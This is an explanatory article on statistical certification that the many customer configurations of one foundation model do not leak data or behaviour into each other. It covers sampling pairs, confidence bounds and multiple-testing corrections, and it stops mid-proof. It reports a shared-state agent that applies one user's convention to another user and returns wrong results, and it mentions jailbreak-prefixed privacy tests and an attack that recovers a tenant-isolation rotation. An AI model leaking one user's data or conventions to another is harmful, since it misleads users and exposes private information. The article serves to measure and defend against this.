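# Statistical guarantees that thousands of configurations of one foundation model do not leak into each other

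## Configurations, leakage and the number of pairs

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once, at great expense, and that many people then adapt to their own uses. A company that sells a language model to businesses usually keeps one shared base model and adds what each customer needs, such as instructions, a small set of extra weights or a record of past conversations. The base model and these additions make up the customer's configuration. Leakage occurs when one customer's data or behaviour appears in another customer's configuration. A customer with confidential records will want a guarantee against leakage, and the guarantee has to cover every pairing of that customer with another.

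### How one model serves thousands of customers

The simplest addition is a system prompt, a text that the software places before every conversation. A memory works similarly, in that the software stores facts about a user and inserts the relevant ones later. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) names ChatGPT and Gemini among the commercial chatbots that carry user information from one session to the next. A steering vector changes the model's internal activations. To make one, engineers run the model on pairs of texts, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't, and take the difference between the activations. They then add that difference to the model's hidden states while it generates an answer.

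An adapter is a small set of added weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. The configuration then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Requests from different customers can then share one copy of W in the same batch, each with its own A and B.

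These methods can also be combined. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) fitted a base model to the values of 152 survey respondents, using prompts, steering vectors and LoRA adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter per value and chose among them for each user and question, so two users with similar priorities could share an adapter.

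*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviews 62 systems built to serve many variants of one base model. One of them, LoRAServe, reports a production model with more than a thousand adapters in a single region, where the top five receive over 70% of requests. Research tests are mostly far smaller. The median main experiment uses 20 adapters, though ten systems report at least one run with 1,000 or more. Those runs measure things like speed and memory use, so they show that serving this many adapters is practical, but not whether customers' configurations leak into each other.

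### What can leak

The most familiar kind of leak is of private data. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) set up three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal) that shared one model and had 100 documents each. They then sent 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. When the search tool ranked documents by relevance alone, 98–100% of the probes returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see. None did when the system also checked ownership. The test measured only what the search tool returned, before the model wrote anything, and an ownership check cannot block facts that the model learned in training.

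Pooled memories fail in the same way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced disclosures between users to a retrieval step that returned another user's entries. Data can also leak through more ordinary infrastructure. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that gave each department of an organisation its own isolated instance but blocked only 92% of attacks in 55 infrastructure tests. The remaining risks were misconfigured credentials and shared logging. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) adds the caches of intermediate results that servers share between tenants to save work.

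Learned knowledge can leak even when no record is transferred. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose software agent notes one user's preferred crystallography methods in a shared playbook. A colleague later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary reveals an unpublished project. Adapters are designed to hold such knowledge, so *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) treats a specialist's adapter as a secret to protect along with the client's prompts. However, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), cleanly separating restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without degrading the model.

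Behaviour and values can leak even when no private facts do. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users from one shared state. In their opening example, a user explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores this convention, applies it to a different user who meant the calendar year, and returns a wrong patient count. Across three datasets, 57–71% of the later users' runs changed because of an earlier, harmless interaction. The researchers chose later tasks related to the stored convention, so these rates would overstate leakage between two customers picked at random. But they show that a scan for private strings would miss leaks like these. A leaked value would look similar. For example, a user might get advice that puts tradition first without ever having asked for that.

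### The leakage rate of an ordered pair

A leakage measurement needs a direction, from a source configuration whose data or behaviour may leak to a target configuration whose output would contain it. It also needs a marker, which is anything in an output that identifies the source. The cleanest marker is a planted one. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends putting unique synthetic strings, called canaries, into one tenant's context and scanning other tenants' outputs for them. A private fact or a distinctive habit can also serve as a marker, but the base model may produce it without any leak.

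Write D for a stated distribution of prompts. The leakage rate from source i to target j is

L(i, j) = P(target j's output shows i's marker) − P(the base model's output shows i's marker),

with both probabilities taken over prompts from D and over the randomness of generation. The subtraction has a precedent in research on memorisation. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a document's memorisation score as a model's expected accuracy on it after training with the document, minus the expected accuracy after training without it. They estimated this by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and found that templated texts with many near-copies generally scored low, because a model could predict them either way. *TRAP* (2026) makes the same comparison with two models, at the price of a noisier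 estimate.

Take three invented customers. The hospital's marker is a planted patient number, the law firm's is a habit of closing with a liability disclaimer, and the retailer's is a plug for its loyalty card. The hospital's assistant adds the disclaimer on 4.0% of prompts and the base model does so on 2.5%, so the leakage rate from law firm to hospital is 1.5%. The leakage matrix holds one such number for each ordered pair:

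| Source | Target: hospital | Target: law firm | Target: retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| Law firm | 1.5% | – | 0.3% |
| Retailer | 0% | 0.1% | – |

The matrix is not symmetric, since the hospital can pick up the law firm's habit while the law firm picks up almost nothing from the hospital. At a threshold of 1%, one pair leaks. The mean of the six entries is 0.35%, so a provider could truthfully promise a mean below 0.5%, but this average-case guarantee permits the leak from the law firm to the hospital. A worst-case guarantee that no pair exceeds 1% would be false here.

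The base model is a convenient but imperfect baseline. The hospital's own lawyers may have asked for disclaimers, in which case the extra 1.5 points have nothing to do with the law firm. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same task twice, with and without the source's interaction in the shared state, so that everything about the target stayed the same. That comparison is better wherever a tester can remove the source, but removing one customer's data from an adapter trained on a mixture would mean training the adapter again.

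### Counting the pairs

Each of N configurations can leak into the N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs of source and target. The median experiment in Kliukovkin's review, with 20 adapters, has 380 pairs. A fleet of 1,000 has 999,000, and a fleet of 10,000 has 99,990,000. Adding one customer to a fleet of 1,000 adds 2,000 pairs, and retraining one adapter means about as many need to be tested again.

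The cost of a single pair follows from a short calculation. Suppose the target shows the source's marker with probability p on a random prompt. The chance that n independent prompts all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n clean prompts can set aside every p that would have made such a run less likely than some tolerance α. Solving (1 − p)^n = α gives the zero-failure rule: with confidence 1 − α, the rate is below

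1 − α^(1/n).

For a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 clean prompts are enough. At 95% confidence the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small clinical trials with no adverse events, favours the exact expression because it works for any α. The base model's rate cannot be negative, so a bound on the target's raw rate also bounds the leakage rate, and there is no need to test the base model separately after a clean run.

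Stricter thresholds require proportionally more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, computes 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, all at the same 5% tolerance. If each output tests only one pair, a fleet of 1,000 configurations needs 299 outputs for each of its 999,000 ordered pairs, or about 299 million, at the 1% threshold. At 0.1% it needs about 3 billion. A fleet of 10,000 needs about 30 billion even at 1%.

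### When some prompts do leak

A single marker in 299 prompts breaks the zero-failure rule, and the Clopper-Pearson interval takes over. If k of n prompts show the marker, the one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which a result of k or fewer would have probability exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which is the zero-failure rule. One leak in 299 prompts raises the 95% bound from just under 1% to about 1.6%. To certify a 1% bound while allowing one leak, a tester would have to plan for 473 prompts.

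The test plan has to be fixed before the run starts. Someone who runs 299 prompts and extends the run to 473 if there is one leak will pass a pair with a true leak rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time, instead of the stated 5%. Published formulas also differ enough to change borderline results. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided interval, which replaces α with α/2 because it also bounds the rate from below. With that formula, 299 clean prompts give an upper bound of 1.2% rather than 1%.

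If the base model shows the marker too, the tester has to sample both models. A safe procedure subtracts a lower bound on the base model's rate from an upper bound on the target's, each at error level α/2.

### What a certificate has to name

A certificate is a statement that leakage is below a threshold, with a stated confidence, for specified pairs and prompts. For the same number of prompts, higher confidence requires a higher threshold. A test of 299 prompts with no leaks certifies a threshold of 1% at 95% confidence, but only 1.5% at 99%.

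Kaur points out that finding no leaks under one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the leakage rate under another, since the failures may occur on prompts that the test almost never draws and real users send constantly. Prompts written from templates also carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. In Kaur's formula, families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 inflate the variance 1.9 times, so 299 such prompts carry roughly as much information as 157 independent ones. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) make the distribution part of the claim by tying each certificate to one written specification and one stated way of drawing the test cases. They redraw every case from scratch to keep the trials independent.

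If Arceo and Narsing's 300 clean probes were independent, they bound the overall leakage rate at just under 1% with 95% confidence. But three tenants make six ordered pairs, and an even split would leave 50 probes for each, enough for a bound of only 5.8% on any one pair. Arceo and Narsing base their own guarantee on the design of the ownership check rather than on a statistical bound. Having 95% confidence in each pair's bound also does not give 95% confidence that all six bounds hold together. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies 50 prompts at 99% confidence each and states that it does not claim 99% confidence in the whole set. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 certifications hold could be as low as 61%.

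### False alarms and false assurance

A test can raise a false alarm, reporting a leak where there is none, or give false assurance, certifying a pair that leaks. The tolerance α limits only false assurance. A pair with a true leak rate of 1% passes the 299-prompt test 5% of the time, and a pair with a rate of 2% passes about 0.2% of the time. The share of certified pairs that leak depends on how many leaking pairs the fleet contained to begin with, so it need not be 5%. The limit on false assurance also assumes that the detector recognises every leak. If the detector misses half of them at random, a certified upper limit of 1% on the leak rate is really 2%.

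The zero-failure rule does not limit false alarms. Suppose no configuration leaks, and every source's marker is an ordinary phrase that the base model produces once in a thousand prompts. The marker will still appear at least once in 26% of the 299-prompt runs. In a fleet of 1,000, a provider who forgot to subtract this base rate would wrongly flag about 258,000 of the 999,000 pairs and would have no practical way to investigate them all. Random canary strings largely remove this problem for private data, but nobody has an equally clean marker for behaviour and values.

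### Five views on what a provider can promise

No published study has certified thousands of configurations from end to end, and people who work on the problem disagree about what could justify such a certificate. Some would test a random sample of pairs and certify the average leakage or the share of pairs that leak. Others would test every pair and make each test stricter to account for the number of pairs. Security engineers tend to prefer separation by construction, where one configuration's data never enters the computation that produces another's output. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one customer's data can change what a system produces, offers a single bound for all customers. Sceptics answer that no test before release can certify the worst case, because nobody may have tried the prompt that triggers a leak.

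## The case for sampling pairs and certifying the average

A provider can bound the fraction of leaking pairs in a fleet of 1,000 configurations without testing most of the 999,000 ordered pairs. The tester draws pairs at random, tests each one, and applies the zero-failure rule to pairs instead of prompts. If 299 random pairs all pass, fewer than 1% of the pairs in the fleet leak, with 95% confidence. People who favour this approach accept that some leaks will be missed in exchange for a certificate that needs few enough tests to renew with every release.

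### Why the sample does not grow with the fleet

Suppose a share f of all ordered pairs leak. As with prompts, n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n, which does not depend on the number of configurations. Election auditors rely on the same arithmetic. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, compares it to sampling well-mixed sand. If a fixed share of the grains is black, a handful will almost certainly contain a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

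Testing 299 sampled pairs with 299 prompts each requires 89,401 outputs, regardless of the fleet's size. Testing every pair among 1,000 configurations would require about 299 million.

The 299-prompt test misses 5% of the pairs that leak on exactly 1% of prompts. Correcting for this by solving (1 − 0.95f)^299 = 0.05 raises the bound on f, the share of leaking pairs, from 1% to 1.05%.

A provider who only wants to bound the mean leakage rate needs even fewer outputs if each one uses a new pair and a new prompt. Then 299 clean outputs are enough to put the mean below 1%. But this guarantee is weaker, because a mean just below 1% could come from every pair leaking a little or from nearly 1% of pairs leaking on every prompt. It implies only that fewer than 10% of pairs leak on a tenth of prompts or more.

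Sampling also has the advantage of not depending on how the model works. A test that runs the whole system can catch a leak through an adapter, a memory or a cache even if the tester doesn't know which one is at fault. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for language models in general in *Lumos*. They think isolated failures are inevitable because there are so many possible prompts, and that methods that inspect a network's weights don't scale. They conclude that statistical certification from outputs offers "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". On this view, nobody can check a provider's promise that no pair will ever leak.

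### Weighting pairs by traffic

A uniform sample gives every pair equal weight, but a leak into a busy assistant reaches far more people than the same leak into one that hardly anyone uses. The tester can measure something closer to the harm customers experience by picking a random request from the provider's logs, taking the customer who received it as the target, and choosing another customer at random as the source. After 299 draws without a leak, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a random request and a random source forming a leaking pair is below 1%.

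The drawback is that traffic is extremely uneven. In the production fleet that Kliukovkin describes, five of more than a thousand adapters get over 70% of requests, so about 209 of the 299 draws would have one of those five as the target. If the other 30% of traffic were spread evenly over 995 customers, each would have about a 9% chance of being a target at all. If every source leaked into one of these customers, the weighted share would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. The 1% certificate could therefore be true even if 33 of them received leaks from every source.

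Outsiders would also struggle to check the weights. Kliukovkin found only one public production dataset with information about adapters, and it comes from an image-generation service. Download counts are a poor substitute. In Kliukovkin's count for seven base models, the top 10% of adapters had 51% of recent downloads, but in an earlier snapshot of 156,438 repositories, the top 10% had 94.2%. The production trace in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) covers only five adapters. To simulate a larger fleet, the researchers divided its 250,138 requests among up to 200 invented adapter names.

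### What a small share permits

One percent of 999,000 is 9,990, so a provider that finds no leaks in 299 sampled pairs may still have almost 10,000 leaking pairs. That is enough that nine customers' data could leak into every other customer's configuration. In a fleet of 10,000, the same certificate allows almost a million leaking pairs. To limit the number of leaking pairs rather than their share, a provider needs a sample that grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size.

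The size of that sample follows from a standard counting problem. Let M be the number of pairs and b the number that leak. If the tester draws u different pairs, the chance of missing every leak is C(M − b, u) / C(M, u), where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items from n. Aslam and colleagues give an approximation for the sample that finds at least one leak with probability c:

u ≈ (M − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)).

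They prove that this is never too small, and that at 95% confidence it is at most about 1.5 too large. For a fleet of 1,000 it gives:

| Leaking pairs | Pairs to test for a 95% chance of hitting one | Outputs, at 299 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 | 299 | 89,401 |
| 1,000 | 2,987 | 0.9 million |
| 100 | 29,483 | 8.8 million |
| 10 | about 258,600 | 77 million |
| 1 | 949,050 | 284 million |

With 100 leaking pairs, the tester can still skip 97% of the pairs. With a single leaking pair, a 95% chance of drawing it requires testing 95% of all pairs. The table also assumes that the test of each pair is always right. If the test catches only 95% of leaks, testing 949,050 pairs finds the single leak about 90% of the time.

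Aslam and colleagues derive b from an election's margin of victory. If someone won by 1% in a county with 400 precincts, a cheat would have had to corrupt about ten precincts to change the result, so the audit can ignore any smaller number, but leakage has no equivalent threshold. Each customer in a fleet of 1,000 belongs to 1,998 ordered pairs, only 0.2% of the total, so all of one customer's pairs could leak without violating a 1% certificate. An average suits a provider or an insurer, who bears the total harm, but a low average doesn't help a hospital whose records have reached a competitor.

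### Choosing which pairs to test

Choosing pairs more carefully can catch some leaks that a uniform sample would miss. Suppose one configuration leaks into all the others, perhaps because its data went into a shared cache. It is the source in 999 of the 999,000 pairs, so a uniform sample of 299 pairs includes it as a source only about 26% of the time. On average, such a sample leaves about 740 of the 1,000 configurations untested as sources, and about 550 appear in no pair.

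One remedy is to divide the pairs into groups, called strata, and sample from each. Grouping pairs by traffic gives small customers their own bound. For example, if 299 pairs sampled from each of ten traffic levels show no leaks, we can say with 95% confidence, for each level separately, that fewer than 1% of its pairs leak. This requires testing 2,990 pairs in total.

The tester can also group pairs into strata by similarity, on the theory that two hospitals are more likely to leak into each other than a hospital and a retailer. The tester then examines a larger share of the risky pairs and corrects for this by weighting each leak by one over the probability that its pair entered the sample. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the classical rule for dividing the tests among strata, which is to sample each stratum in proportion to N_h × S_h, where N_h is its size and S_h its standard deviation. If 5%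 of the 10,000 most similar pairs leak, but only 0.05% of the other 989,000, the standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.022. The rule then assigns 9% of the tests to the similar pairs, which make up 1% of the total, and the variance of the estimate is about 40% lower than with a uniform sample of the same size.

That gain depends on knowing where the leaks are. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) stratified test questions for language models. Allocating questions by stratum size only reduced the mean squared error to about 91% of its value under uniform sampling, while using estimates of the variances reduced it to about 84%. A provider who has not yet found a leak would have no variances to estimate.

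It is also unclear whether similarity predicts leakage. *Mostly Reading* (2026) merged 200 pairs of adapters, stratified into four levels by the semantic distance between their training documents, and measured the change in accuracy. Neither that distance nor the distance between the adapters' weights predicted the change, with correlations of at most 0.016 in absolute value. But pairs from the same domain lost more accuracy than pairs from different domains (0.026 against 0.005), so a simple label such as "hospital" may be a better guide than a computed distance. This is only indirect evidence about leakage, because merging puts two adapters into one model, which a provider serving separate customers normally avoids.

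A random matching needs no such guess. The tester shuffles the configurations into a circle and tests each one as the source for the next. Every configuration is then a source once and a target once, and every ordered pair is equally likely to be selected. For a fleet of 1,000, this takes 1,000 pairs, or 299,000 outputs. A configuration that leaks into all others is always tested as a source, and it leaks into whichever configuration comes next.

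| Design | Pairs tested | Chance of including one source that leaks into everyone | Chance of hitting a single isolated leaking pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 299 | 26% | 0.03% |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| Matching | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

The matching also gives a steadier estimate. In this example, the true share of leaking pairs is 0.1%. The matching always finds exactly one leak in 1,000 pairs, while a uniform sample of 1,000 finds none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (Miglioli and Awan, 2025) studies designs in which every unit appears equally often. For averages over pairs, these designs have the smallest possible variance, and a computer can build them in time proportional to the number of pairs. The theorem covers comparisons that give the same value in either order. Leakage can differ by direction,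 so the matching has to balance sources and targets separately.

The advantage of matchings over uniform sampling shrinks as leaks become sparser. If the faulty source leaks into only 10% of the others, one matching has a 10% chance of catching it, and the tester needs 29 independent matchings, or 29,000 pairs, for a 95% chance. A uniform sample would need about 30,000 pairs. If the leak is confined to a single pair, a matching has no advantage over a uniform sample of the same size.

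### Pairs that share a configuration

A tester may find it easier to set up 40 configurations and test all 1,560 ordered pairs among them than to plant markers across the whole fleet. The choice of pairs adds no sampling error if those 40 are the entire fleet, but if they are a random sample from 1,000, treating the 1,560 results as independent can produce a badly wrong certificate.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 customers leak into everyone, so that 5% of all pairs leak. A random sample of 40 customers will miss all 50 about 12% of the time. All 1,560 pairs in the sample then show no leaks, and someone who wrongly applies the zero-failure rule to them would put the share of leaking pairs below 0.2%. But the tester has examined only 40 sources, each of them 39 times. Forty clean sources support an upper bound no tighter than 7.2% on the share of customers who leak into everyone.

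Aronow, Samii and Assenova describe the same problem in research on international conflict in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013). A change of leader in one country can affect its relations with every other country, so an analyst who treats those relations as separate events will count one change many times. The overlaps quickly outnumber the pairs. Forty units form 780 unordered pairs, but the formula N(N − 1)(N − 2) from *Dyadic Regression* (2019) gives 59,280 covariance terms between pairs that share one unit.

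How much this matters depends on how far leakage is a trait of the source. Let σ² be the variance of the leakage rate across pairs and ρ the part of it that comes from differences between sources, with everything else independent. If the tester draws m configurations from a much larger fleet and tests every pair among them, the variance of the mean is

σ² × [ρ/m + (1 − ρ)/(m(m − 1))].

With m = 40, the 1,560 pairs carry as much information as 325 independent pairs if ρ = 0.1, and as much as 40 if ρ = 1. Differences between targets would reduce the effective number of pairs further. The tester would learn more by spreading the same number of pairs over the whole fleet.

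Aronow and colleagues correct for overlap between pairs by adding a term to the usual variance estimate for every two pairs that share a unit. In their simulations of 20 to 150 units, methods without this correction grossly understated the uncertainty, while the corrected estimate became reliable at about 50 to 100 units. Related prompts cause the same problem, and ignoring how they are grouped can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025).

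However, the correction of Aronow and colleagues is useless when no tested pair leaks. It estimates uncertainty from the differences between each result and the average, which are then all zero, so the estimated uncertainty is also zero. In that case, the tester has to go back to counting independently drawn configurations or pairs.

### What Lumos certifies with 50 prompts

Lumos, which Chaudhary and colleagues posted in December 2025, is a programming language for certificates of this kind. The user writes a short program that defines a graph, whose nodes might be questions or instructions and whose edges connect related ones. On each run the program draws random nodes, builds a prompt from them, sends it to the model, and passes the answer to an automatic judge. Lumos starts every run from the same state so that the results are independent, and computes a confidence interval from them,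 usually the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

The published tests concern single models, but a leakage test would fit the same structure, with customers as nodes and a random source and target on each run. If information leaks between customers through a shared memory, resetting that memory between the source's session and the target's would remove the leak the test is meant to detect. The reset that gives each run a fresh start would therefore have to come after both sessions.

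An average can hide large differences between conditions. In one of the Lumos experiments, Chaudhary and colleagues asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, whether a right turn was possible in simulated driving scenes where the road was always unobstructed. With 200 scenes per condition, the model answered correctly 83% of the time in clear weather and 6% in heavy rain. A certificate for an equal mix of the two would have put its accuracy at about 45%.

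The privacy certificates are more relevant to leakage, but they are very wide. Chaudhary and colleagues took ten prompts from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, that each prompted the model to complete someone's email address. They put random mixtures of jailbreak instructions, meant to make a model ignore its safety training, in front of each prompt and drew 50 such prompts per certificate. They used the verifier from *BEAVER* (2025), which explores the tree of possible answers token by token and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer is safe. Averaged over the ten certificates, the probability that the address stayed private was between 0.39 and 0.90 for Llama 3.2 (3B), and between 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen3 (4B).

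Much of this width comes from the small number of prompts. To combine the bounds for 50 prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues used an inequality from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by no more than

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance and n the number of prompts. The same margin applies in the other direction. Chaudhary and colleagues split the 5% error between the two ends of the interval, so δ is 0.025. With 50 prompts the last term alone is 0.209, even if every prompt gives an identical result. A model that never revealed an address would therefore get a certificate of 0.791 to 1, which is exactly what Qwen3 got for three of the ten addresses. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take 1,024 prompts. The remaining width comes from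 differences between prompts and from the gap between the verifier's own two bounds.

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead drew one ordinary answer per prompt and judged it safe or unsafe, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. They point out that this test covers only the models' default way of generating text, while the verifier accounts for the whole distribution of possible answers.

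The average for Qwen3 also hides a large difference between addresses. For three of the ten, the upper bound on privacy was 0.209, so the model would reveal them with a probability of at least 79%. For the other seven, the upper bound was 1, which is consistent with no leakage. The headline result, that Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private address, averages these two groups, so owners can't tell from it which group their address is in.

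### A company's test with 1,000 tenants

In the published test closest to a fleet of this size, the company Cittela tested its own product. Its June 2026 preprint, *1000 Tenants, One Model, One MacBook*, describes serving 1,000 customers from a single copy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a laptop. As a language model reads, it stores vectors called keys, which it uses to find relevant earlier passages. Cittela's system rotates the keys differently for each customer. The correct rotation recovers them exactly, and Cittela reports that this worked for all 1,000 customers. With another customer's rotation, the keys should look like noise.

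Cittela measured the geometry of 20,000 cross-customer pairs, about 2% of the total. The readings matched the typical cosine similarity between two random directions, which is around 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.09 for the 128 or so dimensions here. If Cittela had drawn the pairs at random and none had exceeded a limit fixed in advance, the zero-failure rule would put the share of all pairs above the limit below 0.015%, or about 150 pairs. But a match with the typical scale describes most pairs, and the dangerous ones would be in the tail. The readings also concern vectors inside the model, so they don't bound how often one customer's content appears in another's output.

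Cittela ran a behavioural check on only 40 pairs, all with high cosine similarity and including the highest of all. Cittela registered the plan in advance and recovered no content from any pair. If the 40 pairs had been drawn at random, this result would have bounded the share of leaking pairs at 7.2%, which still allows about 72,000 leaking pairs. Cittela picked the pairs by hand, so they don't support even that bound.

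Hand-picked pairs can still be good evidence if high similarity makes a leak more likely, because then the remaining pairs should be safer than the ones that passed. But none of the 40 leaked, so the check cannot show whether similarity and leakage are related. Running the same behavioural test on another 299 pairs, drawn at random, would have given a 1% bound without that assumption.

Neither set of pairs covers a determined attacker. Cittela found that someone who sees about 128 vectors before and after rotation can work out the rotation, and the preprint disclaims cryptographic security against attackers who exploit this structure. Cittela's *Verified Isolation Proofs for Multi-Tenant LLM Inference (Lean + Verus)* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of the rotation's geometry and the system's access rules. It describes these guarantees as "structural, not cryptographic", because the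 proofs specify where the system must require authorisation but not whether an attacker could forge it.

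## The case for testing every pair and correcting for the number of tests

People who favour testing every pair argue that the provider owes each customer a guarantee about that customer's own pairs, which an average across pairs cannot give. They want a guarantee that holds for the worst pair, but not for the worst prompt, because the tester can only sample prompts for each pair. For 1,000 configurations, this requires testing 999,000 ordered pairs.

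With so many tests, some will give wrong results by chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the example of 50 independent tests that each have a 1% chance of a false discovery, and together have a 39.5% chance of at least one. The standard correction is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. A provider needs this correction for some claims, but not for the claim that no pair leaks.

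### Hunting for leaks

A tester looking for leaks starts from the null hypothesis that a pair does not leak, and rejects it only on strong evidence. The p-value measures this evidence as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the base model produces a source's marker on one prompt in 1,000, and the target produces it on three of 299 prompts. Without a leak, the target would produce it on three or more prompts with probability 0.0035. That looks like good evidence of a leak, but about 3,500 of the 999,000 pairs would look this suspicious even if none leaked.

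The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerance α by the number of tests K and flags a pair only if its p-value is at most α/K. Each leak-free pair then has at most an α/K chance of a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm in the fleet, called the family-wise error rate, is at most α. This bound holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

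Holm's method gives the same protection under any dependence between the tests and flags at least as many pairs. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Both methods guard against even a single false alarm. An engineer who has time to investigate 200 suspicious pairs may not mind if ten of them are harmless. That engineer can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/K, and flags the k pairs with the smallest p-values. Farzaneh and Simeone state its guarantee for independent tests. For arbitrary dependence, they give the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which also divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For 999,000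 pairs, this sum is about 14.4.

Take the six pairs among the invented hospital, law firm and retailer, with made-up p-values and α = 5%. Each method compares the p-values with its own limits:

| Source → target | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm → hospital | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| Retailer → law firm | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
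| Law firm → retailer | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| Hospital → law firm | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| Hospital → retailer | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| Retailer → hospital | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| **Pairs flagged** | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Holm flags two more pairs than Bonferroni with no loss of protection. Benjamini–Hochberg flags a fourth, but its guarantee may not hold here, because pairs that share a configuration are not independent. If the hospital's assistant has an unusual style, for instance, it may resemble the markers of both the law firm and the retailer. The procedure that allows for any dependence flags only one pair.

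In a fleet of 1,000, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.00000005. A target would have to show the one-in-1,000 marker at least seven times in 299 prompts before the tester flagged it. That nearly eliminates false alarms, but the tester would miss about 95% of pairs with a leakage rate of 1%, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence of safety. Wellek and Blettner similarly warn doctors in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials* that a negative result in an ordinary test doesn't prove that two treatments are equivalent.

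### Certifying that no pair leaks

To certify the absence of leakage, the tester has to reverse the null hypothesis and assume that each pair leaks at or above the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. The 299-prompt test already does this, since its 5% tolerance limits the chance that a pair with 1% leakage will pass. Learn-then-Test, the framework at the centre of Farzaneh and Simeone's tutorial, applies the same approach to the settings of an AI system. Its null hypothesis for each setting is that the risk exceeds a limit, and it certifies a setting when the data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis.

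Drug regulators have long used this reversal, which is called equivalence testing. To get a generic drug approved in the United States, a company must show that the ratio of the drug's effect in the body to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. The drug must pass two tests, one against each limit. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) discusses this problem and its extension to several measurements at once. Leakage has only an upper limit, but all 999,000 pairs in a fleet must stay below it.

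A result from quality control covers this case. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer whose product must meet several standards. The example is upholstery fabric, for which an industry specification listed nine requirements, including ones for strength, shrinkage and flammability. The buyer tests each requirement at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger proved that the chance of accepting a fabric that does not meet every requirement is then at most α, without any correction for the number of tests.

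The proof is short. Suppose the claim that no pair leaks is false, so that at least one pair, from i to j, has a leakage rate of 1% or more. The provider makes the false claim only if every pair passes, including this one. Therefore

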